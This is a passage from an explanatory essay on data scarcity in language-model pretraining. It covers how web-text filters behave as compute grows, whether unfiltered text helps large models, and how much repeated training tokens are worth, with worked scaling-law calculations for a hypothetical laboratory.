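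Training text can get better on average while the last text added gets worse. Suppose one team picks the best trillion tokens from the web and another needs 30 trillion. As filters improve, the first team's text gets better every year, but the second team still has to use pages that the first rejected. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from the FineWeb dataset, contains only 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

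The researchers recognised this limit. Most of their datasets were different selections from Common Crawl, so teams had repeatedly selected from one finite stock, which can improve the data only so much. The experiment didn't cover text from new sources or machine-written text, which might extend the supply. The researchers said they had no particular reason to think machine-written text wouldn't do so.

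### Quality or convenience

Laboratories seem to have used text mainly in order of convenience. They recognised early that Wikipedia was good and trained on it repeatedly, but they also trained on billions of poorly extracted web pages years before they made much use of PDFs or paid for scanned books and news archives. They trained several generations of models on more crudely filtered text before their filters improved.

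The view that the best text was used first is more accurate for web pages alone. Once a laboratory has a good filter, it takes the highest-scoring pages first and moves down the ranking as its training runs grow. Laboratories have only recently worked this way, though, and the ranking changes whenever someone builds a better filter.

The difference affects how much the laboratory in the example can expect from its 135 trillion extra tokens. In the earlier calculation, the run achieved only about 35% of the expected gain if each was worth a tenth of a good token. Now suppose that 10 trillion of the extra tokens come from PDFs, books and licensed archives and are as good as the original text, while the other 125 trillion are still worth a tenth each:

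Effective tokens = 15 + 10 + (125 × 0.1) = 37.5 trillion

With the published Chinchilla constants, the data term falls from 0.084 to 0.065 nats, and the run achieves almost half of the expected gain. The 10 trillion tokens are an illustration, but an amount of that order is plausible given the PDFs and books that labs have already found. This good text added late is only 7% of the addition but contributes almost as much as all the poorer pages together.

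## Whether lower-quality text still helps as compute grows

That calculation gave text from rejected pages the same low value for models of every size. Filtering experiments suggest that the value depends partly on how much compute a laboratory has, because pages that make a small model worse can improve a large one that trains for long enough.

### How a filter is built

Two open datasets from 2024 show the usual steps. Li and colleagues made DCLM-Baseline from their pool of 240 trillion tokens, and Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb. Both teams began by extracting the text from each page.

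Fixed rules then remove pages that are obviously useless. The DCLM rules discard a page if a language detector finds too little English in it, if it repeats too many of its own lines or phrases, or if it has almost no common words such as "the" and "with". Next, deduplication finds pages that share most of their wording and keeps one copy.

The last step is a classifier trained to recognize good text. For examples of good text, the DCLM team used explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and OpenHermes 2.5, a set of questions and answers that came mostly from GPT-4. The Reddit explanations are comments, which Ord had counted among the leftovers. The team trained fastText, a simple and very fast classifier, to distinguish these examples from ordinary web pages that had passed the rules, then kept roughly the highest-scoring tenth of pages.

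Hugging Face had Llama 3 grade the educational value of almost half a million pages on a scale from 0 to 5. Hugging Face then trained a small model to predict those grades, ran that model over all of FineWeb, and kept the pages with a predicted grade of at least 3, which made up less than a tenth of the text.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran the DCLM code on a random sample of the pool and counted what each filter kept.

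| Filter | What it removes | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | Pages with fewer than two common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves | 45.3% |
| English | Pages in other languages | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules | All of the above, and pages that fail similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | All of the above, near-duplicates and low-scoring pages | 2.1% |

Filtering this strictly has raised benchmark scores. Hugging Face reported that training a small model on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

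Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, measured the effect of adding the DCLM classifier to the rules. For models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the classifier raised the average score on ten tests from 63.3 to 64.8. More than half of that gain came from MMLU, which rose from 54.6 to 63.1, while four of the other tests got slightly worse. Their fitted curves imply that the classifier reduces the compute needed for a given average score by a factor of about 2.6.

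### What filtering does to the scaling law

A saving measured at one size may not hold at another. Ardalani and colleagues made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering and 9 by having a language model rewrite pages. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens, and fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each dataset.

Filtering changed both the coefficient B and the exponent b in the data term B / Dᵇ. It often lowered the exponent, which makes the term shrink more slowly as D grows. If filtering had made every token worth more by the same factor at every scale, only B would have changed. In one sequence of filters, the roughest dataset had a B of 1,537 and an exponent of 0.23. After further filtering removed offensive pages, garbled text and exact duplicates, B was 157 and the exponent was 0.16.

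The clean dataset's lower B makes its data term smaller at first, but its lower exponent makes additional text less useful. A tenfold increase in text divides the data term by about 1.7 for the rough dataset but only about 1.4 for the clean one, so the rough dataset eventually catches up. With the published constants, the two data terms become equal somewhere between 3 trillion and 300 trillion tokens. Rounding in the exponents alone makes the range this wide.

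Ardalani and colleagues found many such crossings and concluded that small trial runs often rank datasets misleadingly. When they projected their fits to the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the best number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182. A laboratory that changes its filter may therefore need to change its model size too.

These projections are unreliable. Llama 3.1 used about 4,000 times the compute of the largest run in the study. For the cleanest dataset in the sequence, the fit puts E, the lowest loss any model could reach, at 0.05 nats, compared with 1.69 in the original Chinchilla fit. No model could predict ordinary writing that well, so the small runs almost certainly did not determine the constants accurately. The crossings are good evidence that the best dataset can change with scale, but not of the scale at which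 it changes.

The same caution applies to the study's estimate that removing exact duplicates, which made up 17% of the text, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100. Pages with a high PageRank, Google's original measure of how many important pages link to a page, made better training text than low-ranking pages. But a filter that kept only high-ranking pages did no better than not using PageRank.

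Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, instead describe quality with a single number, Q, between 0 and 1:

L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / (Dᵇ × Qᵍ)

They tested the formula by damaging good text. They took between 100 million and 10 billion tokens of C4, chose up to half of the documents, and replaced half of the tokens in each chosen document with random ones. Q was the share of documents they left unchanged. When they trained a small language model on these datasets, b and g were both about 0.40.

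Because the two exponents are almost equal, the data term depends on D × Q, the number of tokens in undamaged documents. A dataset with half its documents damaged was about as useful as an undamaged dataset half the size. The model therefore learned almost nothing from the damaged documents, but they did no harm beyond wasting compute. Subramanyam and colleagues describe their models as robust to damage because g is well below 1, but this does not mean that the number of effective tokens is robust to damage, since b is just as low. In a second experiment, on translation from English to German, g was smaller than b, and each damaged sentence pair was about a quarter as useful as a good one.

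Like the earlier calculation, this formula treats the value of the marginal text as fixed. It also implies that the better of two datasets is better at every scale, but Ardalani and colleagues found datasets whose ranking changed with scale. Subramanyam and colleagues used only one model size for each task, so they could not have observed a change in the text's value as models grew.

### What the score measures

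In *The data-quality illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested what a filter's score measures, which is not necessarily how good a page is. They trained classifiers on several sets of good examples, used each classifier to select a share of a large web dataset, and trained models with 350 million parameters on each selection. Every selection was large enough that the models never repeated a page.

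Stricter filters generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, the easier half of the school science questions, but often made the models worse at predicting the good examples. For two sets of examples, GPT answers and scientific writing, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the examples less well than a model trained on unfiltered text. This suggests that the filters did not raise scores by choosing pages that resemble the good examples.

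The reason lies in how a classifier works. It scores a page by how much more common that kind of page is among the good examples than on the web:

score = share of good examples / (share of good examples + share of web pages)

Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 1% of the examples and 0.1% of the web. The articles score 10 / (10 + 5), or 0.67, and the physics problems score 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91. A strict threshold keeps the physics problems and drops the articles, although the articles are ten times as common among the examples. Filtering selects the text least like the ordinary web, which happens to suit benchmarks made of exam questions.

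Classifiers also respond to features unrelated to quality. The GPT answers were shorter than most web pages, so the classifier trained on them gave high scores to short pages.

Nait Saada and colleagues then applied a stricter test. If one dataset is really cleaner than another, they argue, a model trained on it should predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on that dirtier text. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling its tokens, but not when they used classifier scores to judge quality. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5%, perhaps because the middling pages were more varied.

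Mizrahi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using an explicit target. They ranked web pages by how closely each one resembled a practice question from a benchmark and kept the top tenth. Results varied widely when they ranked pages by resemblance to other kinds of text. Models with 7 billion parameters averaged 56.0 on the ten tests with no such selection, 60.2 with pages that resembled DCLM's good examples, and 52.3 with pages that resembled computer code. Selecting pages that resembled Wikipedia gave 55.9, about the same as no selection, although GPT-3's filter had used Wikipedia as one of its examples of good text.

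The DCLM classifier and a ranking based on 39 varied benchmarks produced models with nearly identical scores, yet the two filters agreed on only 32% of the pages in their top tenth. This matters for the view that laboratories used the best text first, because each filter rejected a lot of text that the other kept and that probably worked about as well. A laboratory that has used everything above its threshold can therefore find more good text among its rejected pages by changing the filter. Nobody has shown how many times this would work.

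### The best threshold depends on compute

The first clear evidence that longer training calls for looser filters came from models that match images to captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained such models using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. A popular filter keeps only the 10% of pairs whose captions fit best. When training covered 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. When training covered more than 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

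By then, the model had gone through each filtered pair about 35 times and had little left to learn from it. Goyal and colleagues estimated that after four passes, the best tenth of the pairs taught the model less than fresh pairs ranked between the top 30% and the top 40%. The best share to keep rose accordingly:

| Pairs processed in training | Best share, by caption fit | Best share, ignoring words inside the picture |
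|---|---|---|
| 32 million | Top 10% to 20% | Top 10% |
| 640 million | Top 40% | Top 30% |

The top 40% was the loosest setting in this comparison, so the best setting for long training might be looser still. The numbers do not carry over directly to language models, because image-caption models train differently. Each picture serves as a wrong answer for the other captions in its batch, which changes how useful a repeated example is, and these models commonly go through their data 30 or 40 times.

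In those experiments, loose filters worked better because strict ones left too little data. Mizrahi and colleagues reported the same trend in language models that did not repeat any text. They trained more than 500 models and concluded that the best share of text to keep rises from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³. If that is right, larger models gain more from variety, so scarcity is not the only reason to loosen a filter.

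But the models behind their fitted curves used at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with ordinary classifier filters, also without repetition, and found no clear one after allowing for noise. They suspect that the extrapolation explains the disagreement. If the trend continued at the same rate, the best share of text to keep would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Every larger model would then do best with no classifier at all, which is doubtful.

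Even the looser threshold is strict by ordinary standards. Mizrahi and colleagues started with about 24 trillion tokens that the DCLM team's rules had already filtered from 240 trillion. The top 30% of those 24 trillion is about 3% of the raw text. Their result is therefore about fairly good pages just below the stricter threshold, and is little evidence about the value of the worst pages.

### Training on unfiltered Common Crawl

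Mohri and colleagues asked whether a model with enough compute would do best when trained on unfiltered data. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss that could be reached with any model size and any length of training.

The researchers could not train on the whole archive, so they drew 670 million tokens at random from the DCLM pool and applied each of the five filters to that sample. The loosest filter left about 338 million tokens and the strictest only 14 million. They trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version for increasing numbers of steps, repeating the same text many times. They measured the loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of machine-written textbooks and articles. All three are cleaner than the raw web, so the tests did not favour models trained on unfiltered text.

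With little compute, unfiltered text gave the worst results. Even after processing 100 billion tokens, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on four of the five filtered datasets than on unfiltered text, with no sign that this would change. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample beat every filtered version after enough training steps, and the larger the model, the sooner this happened. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37 nats, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text.

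Mohri and colleagues also tested whether the strictest filter did worse only because it left just 14 million tokens. They increased its filtered text to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left in the sample. Unfiltered text still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training. Three easy benchmarks showed roughly the same pattern as the loss, though with much more noise.

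The experiment compares repeating only the good pages in a fixed supply of text with repeating the whole supply, including those good pages. It therefore doesn't show that poor text is as good as good text. A filtered dataset of equal size, made of new pages, might well have worked better. But laboratories that run out of good text don't have that option, so the experiment makes the relevant comparison for them.

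### Random strings and shuffled words

To find out how bad text can get before it does harm, Mohri and colleagues added junk to the unfiltered sample. One kind was nonsense documents, made by picking words at random from 10,000 strings of random letters. The nonsense raised the loss of small models, but this effect mostly disappeared as models grew. Adding a small amount, equal to a fifth of the sample, helped slightly, possibly because it discouraged the model from memorising the text.

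The other kind of junk was real web pages from outside the sample, with the words of each page shuffled. A model with 15 million parameters did worse with any amount of this text. Models with 330 million parameters, trained on about 11 billion tokens, did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest amount tested. That amount was eight times the size of the sample, so only about a ninth of the text was in its proper order. The model trained on this mix was still improving when training stopped.

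Shuffling the words on a page destroys the grammar but keeps the subject matter. If a page about France mentions Paris, both names are still on the page after shuffling, so a large model can learn that they are related. A small model seems unable to use this information without becoming worse at ordinary sentences.

Mohri and colleagues explain the difference with a simple mathematical model. In it, the training data mixes several separate tasks, some useful and some not, and the inputs make it perfectly clear which task each example belongs to. A linear model with enough capacity for all the tasks learns the useful ones exactly as well as it would without the junk. If its capacity is too small, junk can take up capacity needed for something useful. Real language models are not linear, and real junk is not always so easy to recognise, but this explanation fits the main pattern, in which the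 harm disappeared as the models grew.

It also suggests which text would remain harmful at any size. A well-written page that confidently states that the capital of France is Copenhagen looks like a useful page, so the model cannot distinguish the two. To check briefly how common such pages are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords from MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported it and 0.14 contradicted it, and the ratio in the other subjects was similar or better. This is reassuring, but misinformation is likely to be more common on other topics than on those covered by astronomy exam questions.

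### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

The DCLM pool is about 360,000 times larger than a sample of 670 million tokens. To see how the result changes with size, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples, up to 10 billion tokens. They compared against only the RefinedWeb rules because the runs were expensive.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text took much longer to win as the sample grew:

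| Size of sample | Passes needed to beat the RefinedWeb rules | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | About 1 | About 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | About 3 | About 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | About 10 | About 100 billion |

When the sample grew fifteenfold, the training needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text grew about 150-fold. If this continued with the same model, unfiltered text would soon stop doing better, because the loss on new text starts to rise after about a hundred passes. This had already happened to a model with 80 million parameters, which did better with unfiltered text on the smallest sample but not on the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes, so the model has to grow along with the pool for unfiltered text to keep its advantage.

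Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this relationship twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio they give for DeepSeek V4, and once assuming that the model trains on the whole pool four times. Both extrapolations predict that unfiltered text would beat text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules at around 10³⁰ FLOP for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens.

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens processed. At 600 tokens per parameter, such a run would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on 10,000 trillion tokens, which is more than 40 passes through the pool. With only four passes, it would process 960 trillion tokens, and the model would need about 170 trillion parameters to use the same compute, over 400 times as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model has.

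Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so reaching the crossing would take about 2,000 times as much compute. They call that far from outlandish and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP runs by 2030, but the crossing is at ten times that scale. It also applies only to the RefinedWeb filtering rules. Better filters, such as the DCLM classifier, might remain useful at higher compute, but the team did not test them on larger samples.

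The two methods agree closely, and the points lie almost exactly on a straight line on logarithmic axes. But both use the same few crossing points to extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. Their agreement shows that the answer depends little on which of the two assumptions one makes, but the line could still bend between the sample sizes and the size of the pool.

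Several things could move the crossing in practice. The experiments used a random sample, which contains fewer duplicates than the whole archive, so they understate how much of the raw text is repeated. The pool dates from before 2023 and contains little machine-written text, while newer crawls contain more. The team trained only dense models, which use every parameter on every token, but many leading models are now mixtures of experts. The team also kept the mix of text constant throughout pretraining and did no further training afterwards. A laboratory that saves its best pages for the end of the run might get more out of both kinds of text, and it is hard to guess which would gain more.

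### The worth of a rejected page

The laboratory in the earlier example is well short of the point where filtering stops helping. At 20 tokens per parameter, its 150-trillion-token run would take about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute at which Mohri and colleagues predict this will happen for the full pool. It should therefore keep filtering, though probably with a looser threshold than it used for smaller models.

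In the effective-token calculation, the value of rejected text should therefore rise as the model grows and as repeating the good pages helps less. Suppose a rejected page is worth a tenth of a good one in a small trial run but a fifth in the large run. Adding rejected pages to the large run would then give 53% of the gain expected from equally good text, instead of the 35% implied by the trial run. Both page values are illustrative, because none of the experiments measured what rejected pages are worth at that scale.

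A rise of this kind would weaken the best-first explanation of the slowdown. As runs grow, a laboratory has to use lower-ranked text, but its larger models can also learn more from that text. The experiments do not establish which effect is stronger at the scale of today's largest runs. They suggest that laboratories that choose their thresholds with small trial models, as most have to, will tend to reject some pages that their largest models could have used.

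## How much a repeated token is worth

A lab with 15 trillion good tokens can train on them ten times to fill a 150-trillion-token run without using lower-quality text. This takes as much compute as training on 150 trillion fresh tokens. How well the repeated tokens substitute for fresh ones depends on how much a model still learns from a document it has already seen.

Most large language models before 2023 made only one pass through most of their training text. The main exceptions were small collections such as Wikipedia, which GPT-3 and LLaMA both went through more than twice. Two early studies suggested that repeating text many more times would seriously harm a model.

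### Early warnings

For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were fresh and 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the sample was 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the training text, repeated 100 times. It then predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size.

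Repeating a larger sample a few times or a tiny sample many thousands of times did little damage. The harm peaked around the point where the model had nearly memorised the sample. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the model could memorise a sample of that size, but that doing so used up much of its capacity.

The repeats also damaged one useful skill, copying earlier text, far more than others. When repeats made up 3% of the training tokens, the overall loss was at worst equal to that of a model about 15% smaller. But on a test of continuing a paragraph of Harry Potter that had been copied several times in a row, the damage was equivalent to losing two thirds of the parameters. The researchers extrapolated that repeating text only twice could noticeably harm a model the size of GPT-3, though they expected longer training to reduce the effect.

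A year later, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) repeated whole datasets in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*. They trained T5 models, which learn by filling in missing words, on 34 billion tokens of C4 once, on 537 million tokens 64 times, and on 134 million tokens 256 times. More repetition made the models worse, and it hurt the largest models most. The largest model trained on 134 million tokens did worse than the next largest trained on 537 million. Repeating Wikipedia, a higher-quality source, did as much harm as repeating C4's web pages.

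The damage depended much more on the number of parameters than on compute. A mixture-of-experts model with 701 million parameters overfitted in almost the same way as an ordinary model with 784 million, although it used only 39% as much compute. A laboratory deciding how often to repeat its text should therefore probably count all the model's parameters, including those it doesn't use for a given token.

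Both studies tested far more repetition than a laboratory would plan for its whole dataset. In Hernandez and colleagues' worst case, the repeated sample had one token for every eight parameters, so the model could memorise it. A model with 750 billion parameters and 15 trillion unique tokens has 20 tokens for every parameter and cannot store them all word for word. Over ten passes, it sees each document only ten times, with trillions of tokens of other text between repeats. Repeating only the best part of a collection is riskier than repeating everything, because the repeated part is smaller.

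### Four passes cost little

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this milder kind of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. Nesov's claim that five passes are almost as good as fresh text is based on this study.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens each time, changing only how much of the text was unique. When the model made four passes over 44 billion tokens, its final loss was only 0.5% higher than when all the text was unique.

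They also scored a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 19 language tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The model processed 55 billion tokens in every training run.

| Passes | Unique tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 billion | 20.9 |
| 4 | 14 billion | 20.6 |
| 7 | 9 billion | 19.7 |
| 14 | 4 billion | 19.2 |
| 44 | 1.25 billion | 14.1 |

The difference in scores between one pass and four is within random variation, and scores fall sharply only at some point beyond 14 passes. The pattern was similar for a noisier collection of web pages.

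A commenter on Nesov's post objected that large datasets already repeat the same ideas, which would leave models less to learn from later passes. Muennighoff and colleagues tested a narrow version of this by removing documents that shared passages of 100 characters or more. A small model trained on 100 million tokens still did best with 59 passes. But their method could not detect the same idea in different words, which was the commenter's concern.

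The developers of Galactica, a scientific language model, ended training after 4.25 passes because the loss on held-out text rose slightly at the start of the fifth. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar small rises when some of their models began a new pass, but the loss soon started falling again, so the Galactica team may have stopped too soon.

Adding computer code also stretched a limited supply of prose. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower the average score on the language tasks. Alexander Rush, one of the researchers, told Communications of the ACM that they encourage training on unique, good data where possible, but added, "We do not believe that this will be possible for future frontier models."

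### The formula for effective tokens

To predict the loss, Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each repeat is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Adding up the value of all the passes gives approximately:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D' is the number of effective tokens. The constant R* controls how fast repeats lose their value. The team fitted it to 182 runs and got 15.39, which means that each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. After 15 repeats, another pass is worth a little over a third as much as a pass over the same amount of new text. No matter how many times the text is repeated, D' cannot exceed 16.4 times U.

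Ten passes over the laboratory's 15 trillion tokens mean nine repeats:

D' = 15 + 15 × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−9 / 15.39)) ≈ 117 trillion

The table uses the published Chinchilla constants for the data term. Its last column compares the gain from the repeats with the gain from training on the same number of fresh tokens.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Data term | Share of the gain from fresh text |
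|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.084 nats | – |
| 4 | 60 trillion | 56 trillion | 0.058 nats | 96% |
| 10 | 150 trillion | 117 trillion | 0.047 nats | 92% |
| 40 | 600 trillion | 228 trillion | 0.039 nats | 83% |
| 100 | 1,500 trillion | 245 trillion | 0.038 nats | 75% |

If the formula holds at this scale, the laboratory can use ten times the compute by making 10 passes over its text, and gain almost as much as if it had found 135 trillion new tokens of the same quality. But a second tenfold increase, from 10 passes to 100, would lower the data term by only 0.009 nats, compared with 0.021 for fresh text.

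These figures assume that the model stays at 750 billion parameters, about the best size for a single pass over 15 trillion tokens. The law similarly discounts parameters beyond that size, and they lose value faster than repeated text does. If the laboratory enlarged the model to 7.5 trillion parameters without finding more text, the model would perform like one with about 4 trillion.

The value of R* is also less certain than it looks. The full law explains 78% of the variation in loss across the 182 runs. A version without the discount for extra parameters explains 74% and lowers R* to 2.9, which would make ten passes worth 57 trillion tokens instead of 117 trillion. That simpler version probably attributes harm from oversized models to repeated text, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the form of the law.

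The laboratory's plans are also far outside the range of the experiments. Its 15 trillion unique tokens are 84 times the 178 billion in the largest single-pass run described above, and 40 passes would process more than 600 times as many tokens as the longest run in the study. The fit also excluded most of the runs in which extra passes made the model worse, because the formula cannot represent them.

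### When extra passes make a model worse

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, changed the formula so that repetition can do harm. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law is:

L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / (U × (1 + R))ᵇ + P × R × N / U

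Repeated tokens now count in full in the data term, but each repeat adds a penalty. The penalty is larger when the model has more parameters per unique token. P is a constant fitted to the runs. In more detailed versions, the penalty grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats.

With this change, the law predicts that heavy repetition is worse, especially for large models. The revised law also fits better than the 2023 law, even on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published. Lovelace and colleagues used each law to choose a model size and a number of passes for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, then trained the three resulting models. The losses here are converted from the perplexities they report.

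| Law used to plan the run | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 nats |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 nats |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 nats |

Muennighoff and colleagues had advised laboratories with limited text to spend most of their extra compute on more passes. In this test, a larger model with fewer passes did clearly better. However, that model had more than four parameters per unique token, whereas the laboratory in the example has 20 tokens per parameter.

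In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues tested the Chinchilla formula's assumption that more text lowers the loss equally for small and large models. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens and found that having less text raised the loss more for larger models.

Their law, SoftQ, therefore combines model size and unique text so that a shortage of text matters more as the model grows. It predicts the lowest loss a laboratory could reach by tuning its training method, including the number of passes over the text, so that number isn't an input. This makes repetition look like a poorer substitute for new text in large models, because even the best number of passes leaves them at a disadvantage when text is scarce.

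### Measuring repeats against fresh text

In the laws above, the value of a repeated token comes from a fitted formula. Chai and Xiong (2026) measured it more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They trained models of the same size on fresh text and on repeated text, then worked out how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss as the repeats.

For models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. Further passes lost value much faster than Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated in 2023. When the models processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula puts it at about 25.

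Chai and Xiong found that they could predict the cost of repetition from one ratio:

z = R × N / U

R is again the number of repeats after the first pass. Repetition raises the loss by about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte compared with training on the same number of fresh tokens. This loss is per byte of text, not per token. At four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.028 nats per token.

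The ratio helps explain why the early studies disagreed. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on four passes over 44 billion tokens, z was about 0.6. It was about 800 for the most damaging repeated sample in the study by Hernandez and colleagues. The formula exaggerates the harm from repeating only part of the text, but the difference is still very large.

It also explains why larger models tolerate less repetition only when their supply of unique text doesn't grow with them. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion unique tokens, the loss stopped falling after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters, but after only about four for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique web text in proportion to model size, the best number of passes stayed at about four for every size.

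Training on each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per pass, raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte. Repetition also did more harm with code than with prose. After 16 passes, the loss of a small model trained on code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss of a model trained on books had not risen.

### Whether larger datasets tolerate more passes

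Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved a more hopeful result for linear regression, which is much simpler than training a language model, in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*. They showed that the first few passes over a dataset are each worth nearly as much as fresh data, and that the number of such passes grows with the size of the dataset.

In one version of their theory, the data has a long tail of rare items, as in the models of Hutter and of Michaud and colleagues. Further passes help the learner with rare items that it saw but did not fully learn the first time. A larger dataset contains more of these items, so the learner has more left to learn in later passes. Repetition cannot help with items that never appear in the dataset.

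The same reasoning applies to the earlier illustration, in which a model needed 100 examples of an idea but the 15 trillion tokens contained only ten. Training on those tokens ten times would show the model 100 examples. That would be enough if the 90 repeats taught it as much as 90 new examples would, but it may start to memorise the wording instead.

Yan and colleagues tested the result on a language model with 300 million parameters, using 200 million to 2 billion unique tokens for 100 passes. They recorded how many passes it took before the whole run was worth only three quarters as much as the same number of fresh tokens. With U in billions of tokens, the results fitted this formula:

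passes = 0.80 × ln(U) + 5.21

This gives about four passes for 200 million tokens and six for 2 billion. Under the 2023 formula, the same point is about 11 passes for a dataset of any size. The new result makes repetition look worse for small datasets but slightly better for very large ones, since extrapolating to 15 trillion tokens gives about 13 passes.

That extrapolation is unreliable because Yan and colleagues used the same small model throughout, so their larger datasets also had more unique tokens per parameter. According to Chai and Xiong, that ratio largely determines how much less a repeated token is worth. A laboratory that enlarges its model along with its dataset might gain few or no additional useful passes.

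Their main experiments also kept the learning rate constant, while laboratories normally lower it towards the end of training. In the simplest version of the theory, lowering the learning rate limits the benefit of repetition, and this limit does not grow with the dataset.

### Ten passes recalculated

Chai and Xiong's formula gives a much lower estimate of the gain from the laboratory's ten passes. With nine repeats, 750 billion parameters and 15 trillion unique tokens, z is 0.45 and the extra loss is 0.0086 bits per byte, or about 0.024 nats per token. Adding this to the 0.044 nats expected from 150 trillion fresh tokens gives 0.068 nats. The ten passes would therefore lower the loss by only 0.016 nats, about 40% of the reduction from fresh text.

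Another of their results is more favourable. They found that repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, at roughly 2.7 × (D / N)^0.24 passes. The laboratory's model would process 200 tokens per parameter (D / N), so it would reach this point at 9.6 passes. The 135 trillion repeated tokens would then be worth about half as many fresh ones, for a total of roughly 82 trillion effective tokens.

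| Basis for the estimate | Effective tokens from ten passes | Share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of Muennighoff and colleagues | 117 trillion | 92% |
| Chai and Xiong, half-value point | About 82 trillion | About 80% |
| Chai and Xiong, extra loss | About 32 trillion | About 40% |

Chai and Xiong's two results agree for the models they trained but diverge when extrapolated to a model 2,000 times larger. The extra loss depends only on z, so it stays the same if the model and its text grow together. The gain from fresh text keeps shrinking, so at a large enough scale even a small fixed extra loss cancels most of that gain. But the half-value point hardly changed with model size in their experiments.

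The lowest estimate is probably too pessimistic. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens, the extra-loss formula predicts an extra loss of about 0.032 nats. Muennighoff and colleagues measured a 0.5% increase in loss, or about 0.011 nats at the loss their law predicts for that model. If the formula overstates the extra loss by the same factor for the laboratory's ten passes, those passes would achieve about 80% of the expected gain.

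The laws differ on whether repeating the data for 40 passes helps at all. Under the 2023 formula, 40 passes are worth 228 trillion tokens. Chai and Xiong's formula gives a penalty of 0.115 nats, more than twice the gain from 600 trillion fresh tokens, so the model would end up worse than after a single pass. Even if that penalty is three times too high, 40 passes would help less than ten.

### Training methods for scarce text

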